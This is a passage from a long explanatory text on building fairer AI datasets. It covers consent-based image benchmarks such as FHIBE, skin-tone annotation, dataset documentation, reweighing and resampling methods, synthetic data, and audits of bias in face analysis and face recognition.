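Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) shows how difficult it is to fill such quotas properly. Sony published the dataset and an accompanying paper in *Nature* in November 2025, for testing models that analyse pictures of people. Zhao and the three other researchers who wrote the review of diversity claims all worked on it. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers had mostly been testing their models on pictures that others had collected from the web without asking the people in them.

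The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony collected pictures of people for the dataset. Sony considered ten data vendors, gave six of them a small trial and hired four to recruit participants. Participants photographed themselves or sent in existing pictures, and the vendors paid them at least the local minimum wage. Before signing a consent form, participants learned what the pay range was, that Sony would publish their pictures and personal details, and that a stranger might use the pictures for deepfakes or fake dating profiles.

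Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days. It then releases a new version of the dataset and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. Withdrawal does not affect publications or software that others have already derived from the pictures.

These safeguards and practical limits excluded some people. Sony did not accept anyone under the age of majority, adults whose disability or illness could make it hard for them to protect themselves from abuse, or residents of mainland China, four US states and countries under US sanctions. All materials were in English, and participants had to pass a short English test. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, said that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but it raised complicated questions of privacy and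 rights.

Sony wanted roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with more young people and people of African and Asian ancestry than planned, and fewer older people. Even an equal split would have put only about 40 people in each group. By the formula above, a test with 40 people per group can reliably distinguish a 5% error rate only from one of about 27% or more. Comparisons on a single attribute are much more precise. Comparing two halves of the dataset, with about 990 people each, can distinguish 5% from just over 8%.

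Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $156 for each person in the dataset. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $156 each, photographing the 15,500 people in the earlier calculation would cost $2.4 million before fixed costs. Few organisations will spend that on a test set, so a shared public benchmark makes sense even if it is too small for many intersectional comparisons.

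FHIBE's licence permits testing but forbids training, except to develop methods of detecting or reducing bias. Xiang told AIhub that Sony did not want anyone to use the demographic labels to build race or gender classifiers. A developer can use FHIBE to discover that a face detector fails on older people, but usually has to find other pictures of them to improve it. The licence also forbids testing some of the systems that most often raise concerns about discrimination, including certain high-risk applications in education, employment and immigration.

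Meta's Casual Conversations v2 is larger and less restrictive than FHIBE. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. The participants consented and can withdraw their data at any time. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) presents the collection as mainly a test set. The licence allows some training, but not on the labels for age, gender, disability or physical attributes. For example, a company could use the recordings to improve its speech recognition but could not train a model to guess speakers' ages from those labels. The dataset covers far fewer countries than FHIBE, but it has more people per country and includes speech.

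### Recording sensitive attributes

An organisation can learn a person's attributes by asking them, asking someone else to judge from a picture, reading a caption or using software. The choice depends partly on what it wants to find out. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) recommends self-reports for studying how a model treats people with a given identity, and outside judgements for studying how it responds to their appearance. A face analysis model may give different results for a woman whom strangers take for a man than for other women, and the organisation would need both kinds of record to notice this.

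Self-reports spare people from having strangers assign them an identity, but most cannot be verified, and Sony accepted its participants' answers about age and pronouns without checking them. Some people also prefer not to answer, so the data may be least complete for the groups most at risk from disclosure. Sony asked for pronouns partly because people usually disclose them publicly. It made questions about disability and pregnancy optional and published only the totals. This protects participants but prevents outsiders from using FHIBE to compare a model's error rates for disabled and non-disabled people. Casual Conversations v2 does provide disability labels for testing. Ethnicity is also difficult to record because categories differ between countries and the law sometimes restricts collecting it.

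Captions rarely mention skin tone, and software that measures it from pixels can label skin as dark because the room was dim. The software also usually needs a face detector to find the person first. If the detector misses people with dark skin more often, the people it misses get no skin-tone label and are left out of the comparison that would have revealed the problem.

For that reason, many datasets rely on human annotators and a printed skin-tone scale. Dermatologists designed the six-point Fitzpatrick scale to judge how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and added its two darkest types later. Critics say it still distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The Monk Skin Tone scale, developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones and covers a broader range. Adding many more tones would probably not help. An older scale has 36, and Schumann and colleagues argue that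 annotators would struggle to tell so many apart.

Annotators' experience can affect what they see. Schumann and colleagues asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to match people in pictures to the Monk skin tone scale. The photographers judged well-lit pictures first and, about a week later, pictures of the same people in more difficult lighting. Photographers from the same country agreed fairly consistently in both rounds, but the two countries differed significantly on three pictures. The researchers describe two of these in detail, and in both, the Indian photographers tended to choose lighter tones (3 to 5) than the Americans (5 to 7).

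Three differences are weak evidence by themselves, since the researchers tested every picture separately and chance alone could produce one or two. But a larger study with annotators in five regions also found systematic differences. Its annotators could still match Monk's own judgements reliably, even in poor light. The researchers advise using annotators from different places and collecting more judgements of each picture. Annotators who all come from one country may agree closely with each other and still categorise people differently from annotators elsewhere.

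### Labelling and looking for gaps

The same difficulty affects the labels the model learns to predict. Curators commonly ask several people to label each example and keep the majority's answer. This works well for marking the position of an elbow in a photograph, but less well for deciding whether a comment is offensive. Schumann and colleagues cite a study in which annotators who identified as African American or LGBTQ judged toxic comments differently from other annotators. A majority vote can erase such differences even when the curator has recruited a diverse group of annotators. Dismissing annotators whose answers the curator considers wrong can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring agreement on questions that have one right answer, and treating disagreement on other questions as information.

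Checking images and labels takes more effort than organisations expect. Sony's vendors inspected both, but Sony still had to hire its own specialists to examine every batch, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). The vendors used 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers.

After collecting the data, the curator can compare the actual size of each group, and of each combination of attributes, with the plan. In Casual Conversations v2, the median participant is 25 years old in India and 34 in the United States, and the Indian participants include far more men than women. If a model makes more errors on the Indian videos, a developer should compare people of the same age and sex before attributing the difference to country. The curator should also compare missing values across groups, because health records tend to be less complete for patients who already get worse care.

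The curator or developer can then run existing models on the data. In *FHIBE*, the Sony team reported that models for tasks such as detecting faces and estimating body positions tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though results varied by model and task. The team also tested two models that connect pictures with text. CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyles, and BLIP-2 disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural surroundings and, in some answers, with crime. Detailed labels for hairstyle and background helped the team find these associations, which a test with labels only for sex and ethnicity could easily have missed.

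### Documenting the dataset

Later users of a dataset will know about its gaps only if the curators record them. One common format is the datasheet, a fixed list of questions proposed by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The questions cover why the curators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, which uses are suitable, and who will distribute and maintain it. FHIBE's datasheet shows why specific questions are useful. Its opening section describes the dataset as "demographically balanced", but in answer to a later question about subgroups, the curators acknowledge that older people are under-represented.

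Even a full datasheet can contain mistakes. Xiang told AIhub that Sony had collected pronouns, but not gender identity or sex. Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet lists pronouns in most places, but one section includes gender identity and biological sex among the attributes that participants reported. A reader cannot tell from the datasheet which is right.

The STANDING Together recommendations adapt this kind of documentation to health data. Of the 29 items, 18 cover what curators should record, including where the data came from, which groups it covers, how it may change over time, likely sources of bias and whether patients took part in the project. The other 11 are for developers, who should document their choices when they use a dataset and examine how their model works for the groups of interest. Curators who cannot meet an item should explain why. The project's leaders did not intend the recommendations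 as a checklist, and they want readers to treat missing information as a limitation of the dataset.

More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations. In the main online vote, 194 people from 25 countries judged the draft items. An item would have failed only if three quarters of the voters wanted to exclude it, and no item did. At the final meeting of 26 people, an item needed 70% support, and three fell short. The process shows broad agreement about what curators should disclose, but it did not test whether better disclosure leads to fairer models.

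Adopting the recommendations is voluntary unless a regulator or funder requires it. Laws and Cockburn report that medical regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, but that curators still lack tools for applying them and that full adoption could be expensive for health services already short of money.

Documentation was often incomplete for the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed. About three quarters of the papers did not discuss the limitations of their collection method. Only 56% described how the curators controlled quality, and 37% gave details such as how the curators trained and paid annotators. Of 21 datasets collected in real-world settings, 13 lacked information on where, when or by whom the data were collected. These figures come from papers published by 2022 and cover only what the papers reported, so they do not measure how completely curators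 fill in datasheets today. They are still discouraging, because every dataset was presented as diverse and readers would need such details to check that claim.

Users' trust may give companies another reason to advertise diverse data. In an experiment with 597 people, Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, varied the racial diversity that users saw in an AI system's training data and among the people who had labelled it. Users who saw diversity in either one expected fairer treatment and trusted the system more. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people take a diverse dataset as a sign of a fair system.

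This evidence concerns users' beliefs and doesn't measure the system's errors. A company could show the same reassuring pictures beside a model that works badly for one of the groups pictured, and a model trained on equal numbers of people from each group can still have a large gap in error rates between groups. To show that the model is fair, the company would need to publish error rates for each group from a large enough test.

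Letting users inspect training data may not protect them. Penn State researchers had earlier suggested that companies let users review a sample of the labelled data. But in the three experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025), which involved 769 people in total, most participants who were shown skewed data saw nothing wrong. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. Black participants were more likely to notice a problem when all the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that participants mostly recognised bias only after they saw the system misclassify Black people's expressions while getting white people's right. A plain statement of how often a model fails for each group would probably be more informative to ordinary users than a display of its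 training data.

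## Reweighting, resampling and synthesising data

Collecting data from more people is expensive and sometimes impossible. An employer with ten years of hiring records, for example, cannot go back and interview more women. Organisations therefore often adjust the data they have instead, by giving some examples more weight than others, repeating or dropping examples, or generating artificial ones.

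### Reweighing

Suppose an employer has records of 60 men, of whom it hired 40, and 40 women, of whom it hired 10. A model that learns from these records will tend to favour men. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described a method called reweighing, which gives each example the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

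where each P is a share of the dataset. The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, not hired | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.0 | 20 |
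| Women, not hired | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 50% for both groups. The algorithm now minimises the sum of weight × (score − label)², so a mistake about a hired woman counts 2.7 times as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

Equalising the numbers of men and women, by contrast, would not change the hiring rates. If every woman's record counted 1.5 times, the data would contain the equivalent of 60 women, 15 of them hired, which is still a rate of 25%, compared with 67% for men. This could help a model that is inaccurate for women because its training data includes too few of them, but the model would still learn that employers prefer men.

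Reweighing makes sense only if the model should not learn the difference in hiring rates. Kamiran and Calders considered three such situations. Past decisions may have been discriminatory, different people may have labelled different parts of the data by different standards, or the sensitive attribute may stand in for a fact that nobody recorded. Their example of the last is a bank that uses ethnicity to guess whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage. Acting on that guess is illegal even if it improves the bank's predictions.

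They also tested a more intrusive method, called massaging, which changes the labels. In the hiring example, it would relabel ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected, using a preliminary model to pick borderline cases. For algorithms that cannot use weights, they proposed drawing a new dataset that matches the weighted totals in the table. The draw can be random, or it can start with borderline cases when choosing which to duplicate or drop, a method they called preferential sampling.

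They tried these methods on US census records of 48,842 people, in which the share earning over $50,000 was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree (a model that classifies people using a series of yes-or-no questions) predicted high incomes for men 16.5 points more often than for women, and removing sex from the data left the gap almost unchanged at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing generally gave a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, but it is easy to apply and has no settings to tune. The open-source toolkit AIF360 includes a ready-made version of it.

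### Discarding, repeating and shifting weights

Other methods aim for equal numbers in every combination of group and label. Under-sampling randomly discards records until every combination is the size of the smallest, here the ten hired women. The employer would train on 40 records and discard 60. Over-sampling keeps all the records but draws equally often from the four combinations during training, so each hired woman's record is used four times as often as each hired man's.

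Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts the weights during training. A "group" here is a combination of attribute and label.

1. Give every combination the same weight.
2. Measure the model's average loss on each combination.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
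4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and return to step 2.

If two combinations have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and η is 0.1, their weights move from 0.5 each to 0.475 and 0.525 after one round. If the losses stay the same, the weights reach 0.27 and 0.73 after ten rounds. The algorithm concentrates on the combination on which the model currently performs worst, even if it is not the rarest.

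Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such sophisticated methods were necessary. They used four standard tasks: recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, telling waterbirds from landbirds, detecting toxic comments, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each dataset contains a shortcut. In the photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by classifying every man as not blond. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

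| Method | Hair | Birds | Comments | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Under-sampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Over-sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

On three of the four tasks, the simple methods did as well as group DRO within the margin of error. The photographs include only 1,387 blond men, so under-sampling cut each of the four groups to that size and used 5,548 of the 162,770 pictures, about 3%. It trained roughly seven times faster than group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that people who care about the worst-served group should question the habit of collecting more data. They also suspected that the standard tasks might be too easy, which would make the result less relevant to harder problems.

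The sentence task was the exception. Its shortcut is that words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but only 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word. Idrissi and colleagues argue that under-sampling threw away most of the data to remove a shortcut that was seldom useful, and that over-sampling had a similar effect because training stopped early. Group DRO could make a milder adjustment.

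One reason discarding data works as well as reweighting it is that a large neural network can memorise its training examples, including the rare ones. Once it makes no errors on them, the weight given to each error matters little. When a linear model can separate the labels perfectly, unrestrained logistic regression converges to the same boundary whatever the weights. Discarding examples can move that boundary by removing the ones that fix its position. Developers can restrain memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large parameter values. When Idrissi and colleagues limited their comparison to weakly restrained models, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with over-sampling and 1.5 points with under-sampling.

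*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds a theoretical reason, also for linear models. If the data is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the decision boundary towards the small group. Cutting all groups to the same size makes the extremes about equal, which lowers the error for the worst-served group.

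Organisations using these methods still have to record sensitive attributes. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. They could calculate this only because they knew each example's attribute. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for under-sampling and 17 for over-sampling. Balancing only the labels, without using the attributes in training, gave mixed results. Over-sampling the rarer labels raised the average in the table's last column to 76.2, but under-sampling the more common ones lowered it to 69.6, perhaps because it discarded many of the few examples from the rarest combinations.

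### Why balanced data can still produce a biased model

Balancing a dataset can remove associations only between attributes that someone has recorded. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied models that list the objects in a photograph. They trained a second model to guess from that list alone whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half the time.

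The guesses about gender were right 68% of the time with the object lists that human annotators had made for COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and 70% of the time with the object model's lists. The model's mistakes should make its lists less revealing. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the human lists until they were as inaccurate as the model's, and the success rate fell to about 60.5%. They used the term bias amplification for the 9.9-point difference between the model's lists and these equally inaccurate human lists.

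They then discarded photographs until every object appeared about equally often with men and with women. Guesses of a person's gender from the balanced human lists were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but guesses from the lists of a model trained on the balanced photographs were still right 63% of the time. Amplification was 10.4 points, slightly more than before. In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with actions, amplification rose from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

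Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features are the cause. A dataset might contain equal numbers of men and women cooking, with children in many of those pictures. If children also appear more often with women across the dataset, a model that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so nobody could balance the dataset for everything else in the pictures.

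Balancing did make the model's lists less revealing overall (63% instead of 70%), but it also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156 and made the model much less accurate. An adversarial method worked better. During training, a second network predicts gender from the object model's internal representation, and the object model is penalised whenever the prediction is correct. On the full COCO data, this cut amplification to 4.6 points with a small loss of accuracy.

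Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when balancing should succeed. Their balanced dataset uses the same weights as Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, so the conclusions apply directly to that method. They start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow means "influences". For a model that identifies animals in photographs, it might be:

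place → animal → shape in the picture

place → background → colours in the picture

Where a photograph is taken affects both the animal and the background, so polar bears usually appear on snow. Reweighting the data can remove this link between animal and background. Nothing else in the diagram connects the background colours to the animal, so they no longer help the model identify it.

Schrouff and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, the best model trained on balanced data makes the best possible predictions and stays equally accurate if the association between label and attribute changes. First, once the label is known, the genuine signal (the shape) must carry no further information about the attribute (the background). Second, once the attribute is known, the rest of the input (the colours) must carry no information about the label or the genuine signal. These conditions are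 sufficient but not necessary, and a model with a poor internal representation can fail even when they hold.

They checked the theory with pictures of handwritten digits, asking models whether each digit was small or large. The attribute was the colour of a strip at the top of each picture. The table shows the results on test pictures without the association. The last column is the gap in error rates between the two colours, measured by equalised odds.

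| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour associated with digit size, not balanced | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| The same, balanced | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Balanced, but a second clue is also associated with digit size | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Balanced, but digit size and attribute jointly determine the colour | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The third row resembles the children in the kitchen. In the fourth row, the colour still carries information about the digit after balancing, and the model relies on it so heavily that it gets every example in one combination wrong.

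Reweighing can also create an association between sex and an input that influences the label, as an applicant's qualifications influence a hiring decision. Suppose half the men and half the women among the 100 applicants have degrees. The employer hired 25 of the 30 men with degrees, 15 of the 30 men without, 10 of the 20 women with degrees and none of the women without. A model that looked only at degrees would estimate a 70% chance of being hired for graduates and 30% for everyone else, and would treat men and women alike. After reweighing, 67% of the women in the weighted data have degrees but only 44% of the men, because the hired women, who count double, are all graduates. The model's estimates move to 73% for graduates and 24% for everyone else.

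Schrouff and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they predicted whether readers would find Amazon reviews helpful. Joint balancing reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.06, but a model trained on data balanced only by label was more accurate on data like its own training data (0.66 against 0.57). Penalising the model for using the attribute worked better on the original data than on the balanced data. Balancing had linked the genuine signal to the attribute, so the penalty removed useful information as well as unwanted information.

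Few organisations have a reliable causal diagram for their data, but they can still look for signs that balancing has not fully worked. On the blond-hair task, Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still below the overall accuracy of 0.84. The remaining difference suggested that one of the conditions for successful balancing did not hold. To find out which, they trained a model on the original data with a penalty for using the attribute. This almost eliminated the gap in error rates, so a company that monitored only that gap would have chosen this model, but its worst-group accuracy was just 0.15, a sign that another attribute was interfering.

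### Synthetic examples

Repeating the records of the ten hired women gives a model no new information about other women the employer might have hired. Synthetic examples are meant to add this missing variety. An older method, SMOTE, creates a new example at a random point between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours from the same combination. Newer methods train a generative model to produce artificial examples that resemble the data. Many of the models that generate images are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

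Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested diffusion models on three kinds of medical image in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained each generator on real images, conditioning it on the diagnosis and, in some cases, on the hospital or the patient's sex. They then generated equal numbers of images for each hospital or each sex, kept the diseases as common as in the original data, and trained a diagnostic model on the real and generated images together.

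For chest X-rays, Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 images from one collection and tested on another. The average score for detecting five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 45%. The gains were largest for skin images, where they cut the training data to at most 100 examples of the underrepresented sex and tested on patients from a different country. Synthetic images raised the share of dangerous conditions that the model caught by 63.5% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. Over-sampling had narrowed the gap only slightly.

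The skin result depended partly on extra real data, because the generator had also learned from unlabelled images from the places where the team later tested the diagnostic model. Many hospitals could do the same, since they have unlabelled images, but the improvement then doesn't come from the original examples alone. The X-ray experiment is better evidence for the method itself because it did not use images from the second collection. For lymph node slides, generated images combined with random colour changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% over a plain model, but by only 3.2% over a model trained with colour changes alone.

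Other remedies have carried over less well to new data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that stopping models from using demographic shortcuts reduced gaps on the original data, but the fairness did not transfer when the data changed.

Ktena and colleagues warn that a biased generator can make matters worse. It may be unable to produce some combinations of disease and group, produce only one typical version of them, or draw the disease incorrectly, so that the diagnostic model learns to make wrong predictions with high confidence. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three generators that learned from the same hospital records but produced different patient populations, so the differences must have come from the generators. CTGAN generated too few white patients who survived, especially older women. HealthGAN generated nearly the right number, and MedGAN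 generated the right number or too many.

*FairGen* (2026) tries to correct the generator. Its diffusion model produced more realistic images than a standard one, and their quality varied less between groups. Diagnostic models trained with these images improved on measures of fairness by 96% for skin images, 80% for chest X-rays and 35% for brain scans. These improvements are relative, so they could be small in absolute terms where the original gap was small.

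*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives limits on how much harm generator errors can do. To bring every combination in the hiring data up to 40 records, the employer would need 60 synthetic ones, including 30 hired women, for a total of 160. Suppose the generator's error is 0.1 for each combination, measured by the total variation distance between real and generated examples. Multiplying this by the synthetic share of the data gives 0.1 × 60/160 = 0.0375. Ma and colleagues proved that, on perfectly balanced data, training this way raises the best model's error rate by at most twice that amount, or 7.5 percentage points. The possible damage to fairness grows with the square root of the generator's error, so even small errors can matter. The bound is also optimistic for this employer, since a generator trained on only ten hired women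 would probably do worst on the combination it had to produce most of.

With a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic examples is equivalent to reweighting. Synthetic data can outperform reweighting only by filling gaps in a limited sample or by drawing on outside knowledge from a generator already trained on other data. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, SMOTE and a similar method generally reduced the gap in true positive rates more than reweighting did. The results became unstable as one group shrank towards 60 of the 6,000 training examples.

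Even perfect balancing may leave a gap. If qualified women and men have different features, a model with a single decision boundary can correctly identify more of the men, however many examples of each it is trained on. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed searching for the best amount of synthetic data for each combination. Their procedure tries different amounts, tests each on held-out real examples, and keeps changes that narrow the gap without reducing accuracy by more than a chosen limit. In a simulation with a limit of one percentage point, it left a smaller gap than full balancing but was slightly less accurate.

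Synthetic data is less useful for testing a model than for training it. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that generated images of minority patients could help show which groups a disease model performed worst on, but could not establish how accurate it was for any of them. To measure that accuracy, an organisation still needs data from enough real people in each group.

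### Comparisons across many datasets

Researchers have tested many fairness methods on the same few datasets, including the census records that Kamiran and Calders used. For *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 datasets and paired them with different sensitive attributes to make 136 test cases. They compared seven methods with an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits of the data, training 5,440 models in total. Two of the seven methods change the data before training. Neither is reweighing, but one of the other five, grid search reduction, trains the model on several reweighted and relabelled versions of the data.

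Many of the changes in accuracy or fairness were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a method made a model noticeably fairer, accuracy often fell. No method was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations, one of the methods that change the data, tended to rank well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Simson and colleagues looked for properties of a dataset that predicted how well each method would do. The most important was usually how accurately the sensitive attribute could be predicted from the other features. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. All the datasets were tabular, so the rankings of methods may not apply to images or text. Nearly 60% of the datasets came from the United States.

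## Evidence from face analysis and face recognition

In public debate, "facial recognition" refers to two tasks that use different kinds of training data. In face analysis, a model predicts a characteristic of a person, most often gender, from one picture, after training on pictures that people have labelled "male" or "female". In face recognition, a model estimates whether two pictures show the same person. It is trained on pictures of many thousands of people and then used to compare people who do not appear in its training data.

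A gender classifier can mistake a woman for a man. A face recognition system can fail to match two pictures of the same person, which might delay a traveller at a border gate. It can also wrongly match pictures of two different people, which might make one of them a police suspect. Balanced training data could reduce one of these errors without reducing the others.

### *Gender Shades* and the second audit

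In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (under the name Face++) sold to software developers. About 80% and 86% of the people in two benchmarks then in common use had lighter skin, so they built their own test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker skin.

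The three classifiers classified 88% to 94% of the portraits correctly. Their error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women. Skin tone alone did not explain this gap, because Face++ was wrong about only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. A test that compared only dark with light skin, or only women with men, would have understated the problem.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

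| Product | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting more data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM said its new version had broader training data and better recognition capabilities. Each company changed the data and the model together, and neither published results that separate their effects. The new data probably explains some of the improvement, since errors fell most for a group that the older face datasets had largely left out, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

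The companies also knew by then what kind of test they would face. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a test set it had built to resemble the original, far below the 17% Raji and Buolamwini measured. Amazon objected that face analysis and face recognition use different technology and training data, so an audit of one was weak evidence about the other. The objection was reasonable, but it did not excuse a 31% error rate in the product the auditors had tested.

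### Changing the training data on purpose

Unlike the audits, an experiment can change the training data while keeping the model the same. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same small neural network to classify gender on each of three datasets. Two were public datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, which they judged the most inclusive of five they examined. They built the third, BalancedFace, by combining those two with images from other collections, aiming for equal shares of each of 189 combinations of age, race and gender.

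The table shows each model's accuracy by race and gender. The last two rows compare the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, out of five.

| | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| East Asian women | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Racial gap among women (points) | 33.2 | 19.5 | 8.9 |
| Racial gap among men (points) | 27.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

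Bahiru and colleagues report that, compared with FairFace, BalancedFace cut the largest racial gap in true positive rates by more than half among women and by less than a fifth among men. About two thirds of the narrowing among women came from better results for Black women, and the rest from worse results for East Asian women. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

The new training data may not have produced all of the change. The paper describes splitting each dataset into training and test pictures but doesn't mention a test set shared by all three models. It gives no results for infants with the first two models because their datasets had no infants, which suggests that each model was tested on pictures from its own dataset. The pictures of Black women in BalancedFace may simply be easier to classify. The paper's conclusion also credits a training method that penalises gaps between groups,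 but its account of the experiment describes an ordinary classifier.

The models were also weak, getting roughly three quarters of people right in a task where guessing would be right half the time. Extra pictures of Black women may bring less improvement to a commercial product already trained on millions of faces.

Researchers who have tried balancing for face recognition have had less success. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, asked whether recognition is less accurate for women because the training data contains too few of them. They made seven mixes of men and women from each of two training datasets and trained a model on every mix with each of three loss functions. They tested the resulting 42 models on three other datasets.

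Training data with equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. The accuracy gap was smallest when the data contained more pictures of men than of women. That mix did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a company that chose its training data only to minimize the gap would have ended up with a less accurate model for women than it could have had.

A follow-up by Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, suggests that women have a higher rate of missed matches partly because their hair tends to cover more of the face. The gap between the sexes shrank when the researchers chose test pictures that showed equal amounts of face for both. Chen and colleagues would class the hidden detail as noise, so more training examples would not help. The researchers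 also found signs that pictures of two different women resemble each other more than pictures of two different men do, which would lead to more false matches among women.

For race, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that a model trained only on African faces performed more equally across racial groups than one trained on a balanced set. Training on mixes with more African faces also produced more equal performance than the balanced set did, much as some uneven mixes did better in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding more pictures of people already in the dataset could raise accuracy for every group by more than adding new people did, so the number of pictures per person matters as well as the number of people per group.

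Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the training data fixed and varied the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. Models trained on the same images differed considerably in how unequally they treated men and women. An automated search then found architectures that were both more accurate and more equal than the usual ones, and better than the usual ones combined with existing fairness methods. This shows that data is not the only cause of the gap, but because the study did not vary the data, it doesn't show that data is unimportant.

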